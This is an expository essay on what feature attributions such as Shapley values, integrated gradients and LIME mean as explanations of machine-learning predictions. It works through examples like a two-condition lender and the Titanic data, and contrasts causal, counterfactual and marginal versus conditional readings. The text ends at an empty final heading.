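# What feature attributions mean as explanations, and how they relate to causes and counterfactuals

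## What is a feature attribution, and what question is it asked to answer?

A machine-learning model uses patterns from past cases to turn a description of a case into an output. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to predict how patients will fare. Many are black boxes, meaning that people can query them for outputs but their inner workings are unknown or too complex to follow. Feature attribution is the most common kind of explanation researchers offer for black-box models. It gives each input a number meant to express how much that input had to do with the output.

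*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats a model as a function f that takes a list of d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, f(x). That number may be a probability, a score, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. A feature attribution is a list of d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, that divides the credit or blame for f(x) among the features. This definition does not depend on what goes on inside the model.

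In the best-known methods the numbers also have to add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined a family of "additive" attributions by the formula

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each z is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. When every z is 1, g should match the model's actual output. When every z is 0, g equals φ₀, the output for the reference, which is the case or population used for comparison. The attributions then sum to the output minus the reference output, a property called completeness. The formula does not define "absent", and the attributions depend a good deal on how it is defined.

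*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a small example from the passenger list of the Titanic. A simple probabilistic model gives one passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female is the only feature that raises this passenger's predicted chance. Travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly. The model multiplies together one factor per feature, so taking logarithms gives each feature's contribution directly. Most models don't separate by feature in this way, so someone has to choose how to divide the prediction among the features.

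The Titanic attribution is local because its numbers are for one passenger. A global attribution gives one list of numbers for the whole model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A global method gives age a single score, while a local method gives it a different score for each patient. Global numbers can be easier to interpret. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), some are percentages of the variance in the output, whereas it is less clear what quantity the local numbers estimate.

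A local attribution explains the prediction for one individual, so it can differ from the features' average effects. In an example from *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), the average effects of two features, one of them sleep duration, add up to a 9% rise in the prediction. In one individual, the two features reinforce each other and the prediction rises 11%. A local attribution has to divide that 11% between them, perhaps into 6.5% and 4.5%.

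### A lender with two conditions

Suppose a lender approves an application (output 1) if the applicant has a high income and a clean credit record, and rejects it (output 0) otherwise. In the reference population, each condition holds for half of the applicants, independently of the other, so the lender approves a quarter of them. This rule is simple enough that readers can check an attribution against it themselves.

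Take an applicant with a low income and a clean record. The lender refuses her. An attribution for that refusal could look like this:

| Feature | Her value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income | low | −3/8 |
| Credit record | clean | +1/8 |

The two numbers sum to −1/4, which is her output of 0 minus the approval rate of 1/4. The negative value for income is easy to accept. The positive value for her clean credit record is odder, because the lender would have turned her down at her income whatever her record. Whether +1/8 is a mistake depends on what she wanted to know.

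### What "why was I refused?" can mean

She may want to know which inputs the model responded to. An auditor who suspects that race plays a part in loan decisions has this kind of question. The question already has two answers for the lender's rule. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) call a feature globally irrelevant to a function if changing that feature alone never changes the output. The credit record is relevant in this sense, because it decides the outcome for everybody with a high income. But they also define relevance near a particular input. In the same spirit, we can hold the applicant's income at "low" and vary the record, and the output does not change.

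Or she may want to know what sets her case apart from others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, draw here on a survey of the social sciences by Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. They ask "Why P rather than Q?", and the answer depends on Q. If the applicant compares herself with a neighbour who has a high income, a clean record and a loan, they differ only in income, so her record is not part of the answer. Her record matters if she compares herself with the average applicant, because the lender approves half of all people with clean records and only a quarter of people overall. The +1/8 then looks less like a mistake, because it reflects an advantage she has over the reference population, even though that advantage did not get her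 the loan.

An applicant may also ask what would have to change. A high income would be enough, provided the record stays clean. This answer is a counterfactual explanation, which differs from a list of scores. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), some methods look for a subset of features that is enough to change or preserve the output, while attribution methods score every feature. The applicant cannot infer just from the figure −3/8 that a change in income alone would have been enough.

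Finally, she may be asking what events led to her situation. Her employer may have cut her hours in the spring, or the lender may have tightened its rule after a bad year. Neither fact is an input to the model, so an attribution that divides the model's output between income and credit record can't include either.

People also have different reasons for asking. Kumar and colleagues cite motives from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas: respecting a person's autonomy and dignity, teaching people how to get a different result, and letting the public debate whether a model's rules are justifiable. An answer that teaches someone how to get a different result may be useless in that debate. For example, telling the applicant that a higher income would get her the loan doesn't tell her whether the income threshold is fair.

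According to Haufe and colleagues, the designers of a method often don't start by choosing among these questions. Researchers use the word "explanation" for different things without distinguishing them, and they define several popular methods purely by an algorithm, so the method defines the problem it solves. *Evaluation Framework*, a chapter in an undated online monograph, recommends that the person who wants the explanation and the person who supplies it settle the question before the supplier picks a method. This seems right, though in practice someone refused a loan, for example, rarely gets to help settle the question.

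### Observing and intervening

Questions about what brought an outcome about, or what would have to change for it to be different, are causal. Answering them requires distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. For example, falling air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms. A low reading is therefore good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger gives no further reason to expect one.

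Suppose that storms come on one day in ten, and on six in ten of the days when the barometer reads low. Then

P(storm | reading = low) = 0.6

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.1

The first line is about observing. The "do" in the second marks an intervention, which Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, define as a change to a variable by some mechanism outside the model (here a model of the weather). Judea Pearl, in *Bayesianism and Causality*, uses this distinction to separate statistics from causation. A statistical concept is one that can be defined from a distribution of observed variables, and we can't learn from that distribution alone how it would change if outside conditions changed. Years of weather records would give the 0.6, but getting the 0.1 from them also requires an assumption about what causes what.

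On one influential view, causes are handles for manipulating effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that this view is popular among social scientists and statisticians despite many philosophical difficulties. Ordinary people also seem to understand the difference between observing an event and producing it. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments in which people learned about a causal system purely by observation and then made predictions. Their predictions differed depending on whether they believed someone had merely observed an event or had actively produced it. So a reader of attributions can probably avoid confusing the two if told which one a number describes.

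Suppose a forecasting model takes a barometer reading as an input. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several senses in which an input can matter. The reading matters functionally, because feeding in a lower number changes the forecast. It matters statistically, because readings and storms are associated. It also matters for prediction, at least if the model has no better measure of air pressure, because the forecasts would get worse without it. But it doesn't matter causally, because forcing the needle to a different value wouldn't change the chance of a storm. A large attribution to the reading could therefore describe the model accurately without helping anyone prevent a storm.

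That is the difference between a model-level question, which concerns how the output depends on the numbers fed into the model, and a world-level question, which concerns how the things behind those numbers affect one another or the real outcome. The monograph's chapter *Shapley Explanations* has a good pair of examples, for a model that predicts default from loan amount, income and savings. "What if I resubmit my application and say my income is X?" is a model-level question. "What if I increase my income to X?" is a world-level one. If the applicant always puts a fixed share of her pay into savings, a real raise changes two of the model's inputs, while a new figure on the form changes one. (In the lender's population income and credit record are independent, and the example assumes that neither affects the other, so there this gap does not open.)

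Claiming that a change would affect the real outcome goes further than claiming that it would affect the model's prediction. Haufe and colleagues observe that people who recommend a change such as "increase salary" typically assume that it will improve the real chance of repayment as well as the model's estimate. In their medical analogy, a disease produces a symptom, and a model uses the symptom to predict the disease. Treating the symptom may well change the prediction without affecting the disease.

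Keeping the levels apart also softens a disagreement. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state about how the data were generated. According to *Shapley Explanations*, the model alone is enough to answer causal questions about the model, because anyone with access can set the inputs and observe the output. Both can be right, because intervening on income can mean entering a different number, which requires only the model, or changing what somebody earns, which requires knowing a lot about the world.

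### From dividing a payoff to explaining an output

The arithmetic behind most of these attributions comes from game theory, where it was used to divide money. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* as a way to value the prospect of having to play a game, and proved that three simple axioms determine that value uniquely. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. One of its examples is a market in gloves, where a pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If two people each own a right glove and a third owns the only left glove, the third gets two thirds of the dollar and the others get a sixth each.

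Statisticians arrived at the same averaging from a different problem. When the predictors in a regression are correlated, it is hard to divide the explained variance among them. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each predictor's added contribution over all possible orderings. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) attributes the lack of interest at the time to the computation required, since even ten predictors require 1,024 regressions. Lipovetsky and Conklin largely reinvented the method in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), this time drawing explicitly on Shapley.

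Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to single predictions. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and measured the change in the output. This fails even for "1 OR 1", where the answer is still 1 when either value is hidden, so both values appear to contribute nothing. Considering every subset of the values instead gives each value 1/8. The two shares add up to 1/4, the difference between the 3/4 chance of a 1 when both values are unknown and the certainty of a 1 when they are known.

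Lundberg and Lee extended Štrumbelj's method in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), then named the approach SHAP and released a software package for it. Their 2017 paper showed that six existing methods share the additive form and that, once you choose how to represent missing features, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable.

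## What does a Shapley value say about a single output?

Adding a feature can change a prediction by different amounts, depending on which other features are already present. The Shapley value averages those amounts. Calculating it requires a value function v, which defines the output when only the features in a coalition S are present. For the lender, v(S) can be the approval rate among people who share the applicant's values on the features in S. Definitions of v differ, but Sarpong and Commey note that the two main ones agree when features are independent, as the lender's are.

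The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the d features join one at a time in random order. The second bracket is what i contributes when it joins S. So φᵢ is i's average contribution over all orders.

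With two features there are only two orders. Suppose a lender approves an applicant with a high income and a clean record. With neither feature present, v is the general approval rate, 0.25. It is 0.5 with either her income or her record alone, and 1 with both. Her income adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its average is 0.375. Her record also gets 0.375, and the two add up to 0.75, which is her output of 1 minus the reference output of 0.25.

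For the refused applicant with a low income and a clean record, v is again 0.25 with no features present. It falls to 0 with her income alone, rises to 0.5 with her record alone, and is 0 with both. For someone who fails both conditions, v is 0 whenever either feature is present.

| Applicant | Income adds (first / second) | Record adds (first / second) | Shapley values (income, record) |
|---|---|---|---|
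| High income, clean record | +0.25 / +0.5 | +0.25 / +0.5 | +0.375, +0.375 |
| Low income, clean record | −0.25 / −0.5 | +0.25 / 0 | −0.375, +0.125 |
| Low income, bad record | −0.25 / 0 | −0.25 / 0 | −0.125, −0.125 |

The same low income gets −0.375 for the applicant with a clean record and −0.125 for the applicant with a bad one. When the record is counted first, a clean record raises the applicant's chances, and the low income then lowers them. A bad record already reduces the chances to zero, so adding the low income changes nothing.

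The approved applicant's Shapley value of 0.375 for income means that adding her high income raises the expected output by 0.375, averaged over all orders in which her feature values can be added. Values not yet added are filled in from the reference population.

The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* shows what this involves in a larger model, which prices an apartment at €300,000 against an average of €310,000. The nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the storey nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. To sample one contribution of the ban, the software picks a random "donor" apartment from the data and copies its values for the missing features. In one draw, the predicted price is €310,000 with the ban and €320,000 without it, a contribution of −€10,000. The −€50,000 is an average over many draws and coalitions.

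A Shapley value can also hide variation in the contributions it averages. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a model's prediction for an eight-year-old boy travelling first class on the Titanic. His age raises his predicted chance of survival in each of 25 random orders, and its Shapley value is about 0.25. His fare and class get small positive values (0.014 and 0.025), but each raises the prediction in some orders and lowers it in others. Fare and class interact, and the chapter advises caution in reading their values separately. The lender's rule is a mild example of the same problem, since the +0.125 for a refused applicant's clean record is the average of 0.25 in one order and 0 in the other.

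### What the 0.375 is not

Several simpler readings of the approved applicant's 0.375 sound plausible, and the rule is small enough to check them.

The Shapley value of her income averages the 0.25 that income adds when nothing is yet known about the record with the 0.5 it adds when it comes in second. The 0.5 is also how much the expected output would drop if her income were replaced with that of a random member of the population, since half the draws would be high and half low. The Shapley value therefore differs from that drop. It also differs from the drop if her income were low, which would be from 1 to 0 because the lender would refuse her.

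A Shapley value also doesn't measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input. If the lender's model only checks whether income in dollars is above a threshold, a small raise doesn't change the output for someone already above it, even if their income has a large Shapley value. In smoother models, even the sign can mislead about which direction the output would move. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2, but any change in x from there lowers the output.

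People may also mistake the Shapley value for the amount the output would drop if the model were fitted without the feature. Suppose an analyst fits a new model to the lender's decisions using only the credit record. Its best estimate for a clean record is 0.5, so the approved applicant's output would drop by 0.5. If the data also contained a close stand-in for income, such as rent, the new model could use that instead, and the output might barely drop. An older method does retrain the model on every subset of features and averages the differences. Lundberg and Lee call it Shapley regression values and treat it as a separate member of the family.

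Only the full sum of the baseline and all the attributions has to match the model's output, so reading partial sums as approval rates is a subtler mistake. Adding 0.375 for income to the baseline of 0.25 gives 0.625, but the approval rate among people with high incomes is 0.5. For the refused applicant with the clean record, adding the income attribution of −0.375 to the baseline gives −0.125, which is impossible as an approval rate.

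### Linear models

Most of these readings would be right, or nearly right, if the model were linear. Suppose

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

and the features are independent. Then v(S) is the same formula with the actual value xⱼ for each feature in S and the population mean μⱼ for every other feature. Bringing in feature i replaces μᵢ with xᵢ and leaves all the other terms alone, so

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

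for every S. All orders give the same contribution, and the Shapley value is the coefficient times the distance from the mean. If a model adds €2,000 to a price for each square metre, an apartment 10 square metres smaller than average gets −€20,000 for its size. Replacing its size with the average would raise the prediction by exactly that much. An apartment of average size gets 0, however heavily the model weights size.

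The lender's rule can be put in a similar form. Code a high income and a clean record as 1 and their opposites as 0, so that the rule is f = x₁x₂ and both means are 0.5. Income adds (x₁ − μ₁)μ₂ when it comes in first and (x₁ − μ₁)x₂ when it comes in second. The average is

φ₁ = (x₁ − μ₁) × (x₂ + μ₂)/2

This is again a feature's distance from its mean times a coefficient, but the coefficient is now halfway between the other feature's mean and its actual value. The refused applicant gets +0.125 for her clean record because her record is 0.5 above the mean and its coefficient is 0.25, halfway between the average income of 0.5 and her own income of 0. If the coefficient were just her own income, both it and the attribution would be 0.

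### What each axiom adds

Researchers now usually list four axioms behind Shapley's uniqueness proof: completeness, symmetry, the dummy property and additivity. Each helps determine what a Shapley value means.

Because of completeness, the lender's attributions add up to a difference in approval rates, so each is measured in units of approval rate. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider completeness clearly desirable when somebody uses the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium. Some averaging rules lack this property, including the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which gives all coalitions equal weight. If an output is 1 when three features are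 all present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

Symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions if they add the same amount to every coalition. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can do so alone, so each gets 1/3. A feature's Shapley value reflects its role in the outcome, which can be quite different from its size.

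The axiom concerns the value function, though, so two features can get unequal shares even when the model treats them alike. Suppose only a fifth of the population had high incomes, while half still had clean records. Under the same rule, the approved applicant would then get 0.6 for her income and 0.3 for her record. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find the same effect in a model that just adds two features.

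Under the dummy property, a feature that never changes v gets zero, so a feature with a non-zero attribution must change v for at least one coalition. A feature that changes v can still get zero if it raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others, and these changes average out to zero. The property also doesn't guarantee zero for a feature that merely makes no difference in the case at hand. The refused applicant's record can't change her outcome, but it isn't a dummy because it changes v when her income is missing.

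Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of the attributions for those two. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so an analyst can calculate the forest's Shapley values by averaging those of the trees. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) makes the same point about models that vote with different weights.

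Additivity also determines how credit for joint effects is divided. The uniqueness proof uses games whose value is 1 if all the members of some group T are present and 0 otherwise. In each such game, the dummy property gives everyone outside T nothing, and symmetry and completeness give each member of T an equal share. Any value function is the reference output plus a weighted sum of these games, so additivity fixes its attributions.

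For the approved applicant, the weights are +0.25 for income alone, +0.25 for the record alone and +0.25 for the pair. Each feature's Shapley value is its own weight plus half of the pair's, or +0.375. For the refused applicant with the clean record, the weights are −0.25 for income, +0.25 for the record and −0.25 for the pair. The pair's weight is negative because the separate effects cancel and would leave her at the average of 0.25, but her actual output is 0. Half of that shortfall goes to income, making −0.375, and half to her record, making +0.125. The equal split comes from the axioms, not from the lender's rule.

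### The objection to additivity

Of the four axioms, additivity has the least obvious justification. Kumar and colleagues point out that the sum of two games often has no particular meaning, and they cite Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook. Other rules satisfy the remaining three axioms, including one that gives dummy features zero and divides the total equally among all the others. That rule would give the refused applicant −0.125 for her low income and −0.125 for her clean record.

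Kumar and colleagues accept that this alternative is useless for a linear model, since it ignores the coefficients. So additivity matters for models that add up their inputs. But Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative about models that don't. If a model multiplies d independent features that each average zero, then v is zero unless every feature is present, and each feature gets f(x)/d whatever its value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

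The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, because the product would be zero if either factor were zero. But it is useless for predicting how the output changes when a feature changes. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by one per cent. Kumar and colleagues rightly object to this second use.

Additivity has several defenses. Sundararajan and Najmi describe attribution as a kind of forced linearization, so it should at least preserve whatever is already linear in the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, find completeness and the dummy property too restrictive, and of the usual axioms they keep only linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting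 subgames of the one under study, so nobody has to make sense of adding the lender's rule to an unrelated model.

Lundberg and Lee, following a 1985 result by H. P. Young, replace additivity with consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution must not fall. They also argued that this made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Always adding the features in the same order satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three properties. With income always first, the approved applicant would get 0.25 for income and 0.5 for her record. So the uniqueness result also needs symmetry.

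*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) replaces additivity with a requirement that no group of players can gain by shifting worth among its subgroups or by lowering its own worth. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value among people who might collude, but it has little bearing on models because features can't collude. Consistency applies to models much better.

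Someone who rejects additivity but accepts consistency and symmetry must therefore still accept the Shapley value, including its equal splits. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* raises what seems a deeper worry. The aim in a game is to divide a payoff among the players, but people who study a model want to know how the features affect the output, and the answer need not be a division.

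### Integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME

Other methods also give one number per feature, and three of them give different numbers for even a small model. Let f = x₁x₂², with (1, 1) as the input, where the output is 1, and (0, 0) as the reference.

Neither feature adds anything while the other is at zero, so whichever comes in second adds the whole 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

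The gradient consists of the slopes at the case itself, which are x₂² = 1 in x₁ and 2x₁x₂ = 2 in x₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the slope in each feature along the straight line from the reference to the case and multiplies that average by the feature's change. At a fraction α of the way, both features equal α. The slope in x₁ is α², which averages 1/3 over the line, and the slope in x₂ is 2α², which averages 2/3. Both features change by 1, so the attributions are 1/3 and 2/3.

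| Method | Attribution | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | How much does each feature add, on average, when the features switch from reference to actual values one at a time? |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3, 2/3 | 1 | How much of the rise comes through each feature when all of them move from reference to actual values together? |
| Gradient | 1, 2 | 3 | How fast would the output change if this feature moved slightly from where it is now? |

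None of the three is wrong. The gradient doesn't divide the output among the features, so its sum of 3 has no particular meaning. The gradient can also be zero for a feature that accounts for the entire change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from a reference of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

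Both of the other methods are complete, but they use different parts of the model. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that, with a single reference point, the Shapley value depends only on the corners, the inputs where every feature has either its reference value or its actual one. In the example, replacing x₂² with x₂¹⁰ doesn't change the model's output at any corner, so the Shapley values stay at 1/2 each, while integrated gradients would change to 1/11 and 10/11. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change into many small steps, treating every step as a separate player, and calculating Shapley values for the steps. As the steps shrink, each feature's total approaches its integrated gradients value, provided the model is smooth.

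Shapley's four axioms aren't enough to choose between Shapley values and integrated gradients. Shapley proved that they determine a single method for games in which a player is either in or out. But once features can take intermediate values and the axioms apply to the model's function itself, infinitely many methods satisfy all four, according to Sundararajan and Najmi, and singling one out takes further axioms. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality: if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), it divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one. The Shapley values are 170 and 46. Shapley values have a different property, which integrated gradients lacks. If a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers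 its attribution.

Intuition doesn't always settle the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value either. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the reference to (1, 3). The Shapley value gives each variable 1/2, because raising either one alone from 0 leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer here is "somewhat subjective".

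The two methods may differ only modestly in practice. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the methods agree on models that add up separate effects and on plain products such as x₁x₂. They also fitted neural networks to simulated data, compared the attributions at 100 points, and judged the differences not very large. They recommend the Shapley version mainly because integrated gradients requires a smooth model, which excludes decision trees and rules like the lender's. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show more generally that, for a smooth model, any reasonably stable method that satisfies completeness, the dummy property and linearity comes close to the gradient times the distance from the reference. The error grows with the model's curvature, so the choice of method matters most for strongly curved models.

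*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and keeping only a few features. The coefficients give the short, weighted list of features that best imitates the model near this case. They depend on how "near" is defined, and they need not add up to the output.

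Such a list can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. In the post they examined, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

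Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if one drops the limit on the number of features and changes the weights. The new weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the fit must be exact there. A Shapley attribution is thus also a linear approximation to v. It is exact at the reference and at the case but only a weighted best fit in between, which is why the lender's running totals came out wrong.

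## What does it mean to leave a feature out?

A model that expects ten inputs can't run on six, so the other four still need values. How those values are chosen hardly matters for the lender, whose two features are independent. But in most real data the features depend on one another, and different choices can produce very different attributions. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function, which depends on how the missing inputs are filled in, as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

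Suppose a model uses income and rent, and we want its output for an applicant when only her low income is present. We could combine her income with the rent of each person in the reference data, including people in penthouses, and average the outputs. This is the marginal value function:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here x_S stands for the applicant's values on the features that are present, and X_R for a randomly drawn person's values on the remaining features. E is the average over such draws. Alternatively, we could average only over people who earn what she earns, most of whom pay low rents. This is the conditional value function:

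v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Software often calls the marginal version "interventional". *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) says that the conditional version is also called "observational" and that the debate about when to use each is ongoing.

### Credit for a feature the model doesn't use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a tiny model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always have the same value. For a case where both are 1, the value functions are:

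| Features present | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (x₁, x₂) | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

The model doesn't use x₂, but anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁. Under the conditional version, x₂ therefore adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 1/4. Under the marginal version, it adds nothing in either position. The conditional result doesn't violate the dummy property, because that property concerns v, and x₂ does change the conditional v. Janzing and colleagues reply that we care about whether f depends on x₂.

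The versions also differ when the model uses both features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give formulas for linear models with normally distributed features. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with both features standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Among people with x₁ = 1, the average x₂ is ρ, and the same holds the other way round. The conditional v is then 0 with no features, 3 + ρ with x₁ alone, 1 + 3ρ with x₂ alone, and 4 with both, so

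φ₁ = ½ [ (3 + ρ) + (4 − 1 − 3ρ) ] = 3 − ρ

φ₂ = ½ [ (1 + 3ρ) + (4 − 3 − ρ) ] = 1 + ρ

With no correlation, the conditional values are (3, 1), the same as the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.5 they are (2.5, 1.5), and as the correlation approaches 1 they approach (2, 2). The marginal values are (3, 1) at every correlation.

When x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated, the models 4x₁, 3x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ give the same output for everyone in the population. The conditional values are (2, 2) for all three. The marginal values are (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2), so they differ between formulas that we couldn't tell apart using any real case.

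Conditional values can have the opposite sign from the one the formula suggests. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = 100x + y in a population where (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y always raises the output slightly. Yet the conditional attribution to y is about +16 for the case (1, 0) and about −8 for the case (1, 1). Every case with y = 0 has x = 1, so a low y is good evidence of a high x, and x accounts for nearly all of the output. The marginal attributions to y are −0.67 and +0.33, as the formula suggests.

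### The causal argument for the marginal version

A model's inputs cause its output, in the plain sense that a computer calculates one from the other. Janzing and colleagues infer that, to find the effect of some inputs, we should set them instead of looking at cases that happen to have those values. Suppose a common cause ties three features together. Among cases with an unusual x₁, the other two features tend to be unusual as well, so the average output in those cases partly reflects their influence. Setting x₁ from outside breaks its tie to the other two but leaves their joint distribution alone, including any dependence between them. Writing Y for the model's output,

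E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function.

Because features in the world can affect each other, as pay affects savings, Janzing and colleagues apply the intervention to the number that somebody enters into the model and not to what the person earns. The argument therefore requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, and it supports the marginal version only for model-level questions. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal graph to intervene on the features themselves, and arrives at the marginal values again when a common cause explains the dependence.)

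Their experiments add less to the case for marginal values than their argument does. They used linear models, defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and found that marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones. But in a linear model the marginal value is exactly that product, so their definition of the correct attribution already determined the result.

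### Many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the conditional version, as part of a broader criticism. Shapley's proof gives a unique attribution for each value function but doesn't determine which value function to use. Researchers have chosen different ones: some retrain the model on every subset of features, some condition on the features that are present, some draw the absent features from data, and some copy them from a single reference case. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the results differ too much for the uniqueness proof to justify any of them.

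The marginal version comes in two forms. Janzing and colleagues draw the values of all the absent features from the same person, while Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method by Datta, Sen and Zick, draws each value separately. Take f = x₁x₂ in a population where half the people have 1 on both features and the rest have 0 on both. The reference output is 1/2 if we draw the features together and 1/4 if we draw them separately. Since f = 1 at (1, 1), the amount to divide between the two features there is 1/2 with joint draws and 3/4 with separate draws.

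Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which takes the absent features from one reference case, x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

Averaging Baseline Shapley over reference cases from a population gives the marginal version. Baseline Shapley has its own uniqueness proof, with axioms about the model f instead of the value function v. One axiom requires a temperature feature to get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The proof closes the gap left by axioms that only cover v, though the user still has to choose the reference case x′.

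Sundararajan and Najmi and Janzing and colleagues agree about dummy features but disagree about symmetry. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. A tenth of the population has x₁ = 2, and half has x₂ = 2. For a person with both features equal to 2, the attributions are 0.9 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ under either value function. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because a reader might conclude that the model treats the features differently. Janzing and colleagues think the result makes sense. This person's x₁ is farther above its mean than her x₂, so it explains more of why her output is above average, and a feature at its mean would explain none of it.

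That seems right for an attribution that divides a difference from the average. When the two features have equal values in the explained case and equal values in the reference case, Baseline Shapley does have the symmetry that Sundararajan and Najmi want. They themselves note that when the references come from a population, symmetry requires both the model and the population to be symmetric in the two features.

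### Impossible inputs and hidden proxies

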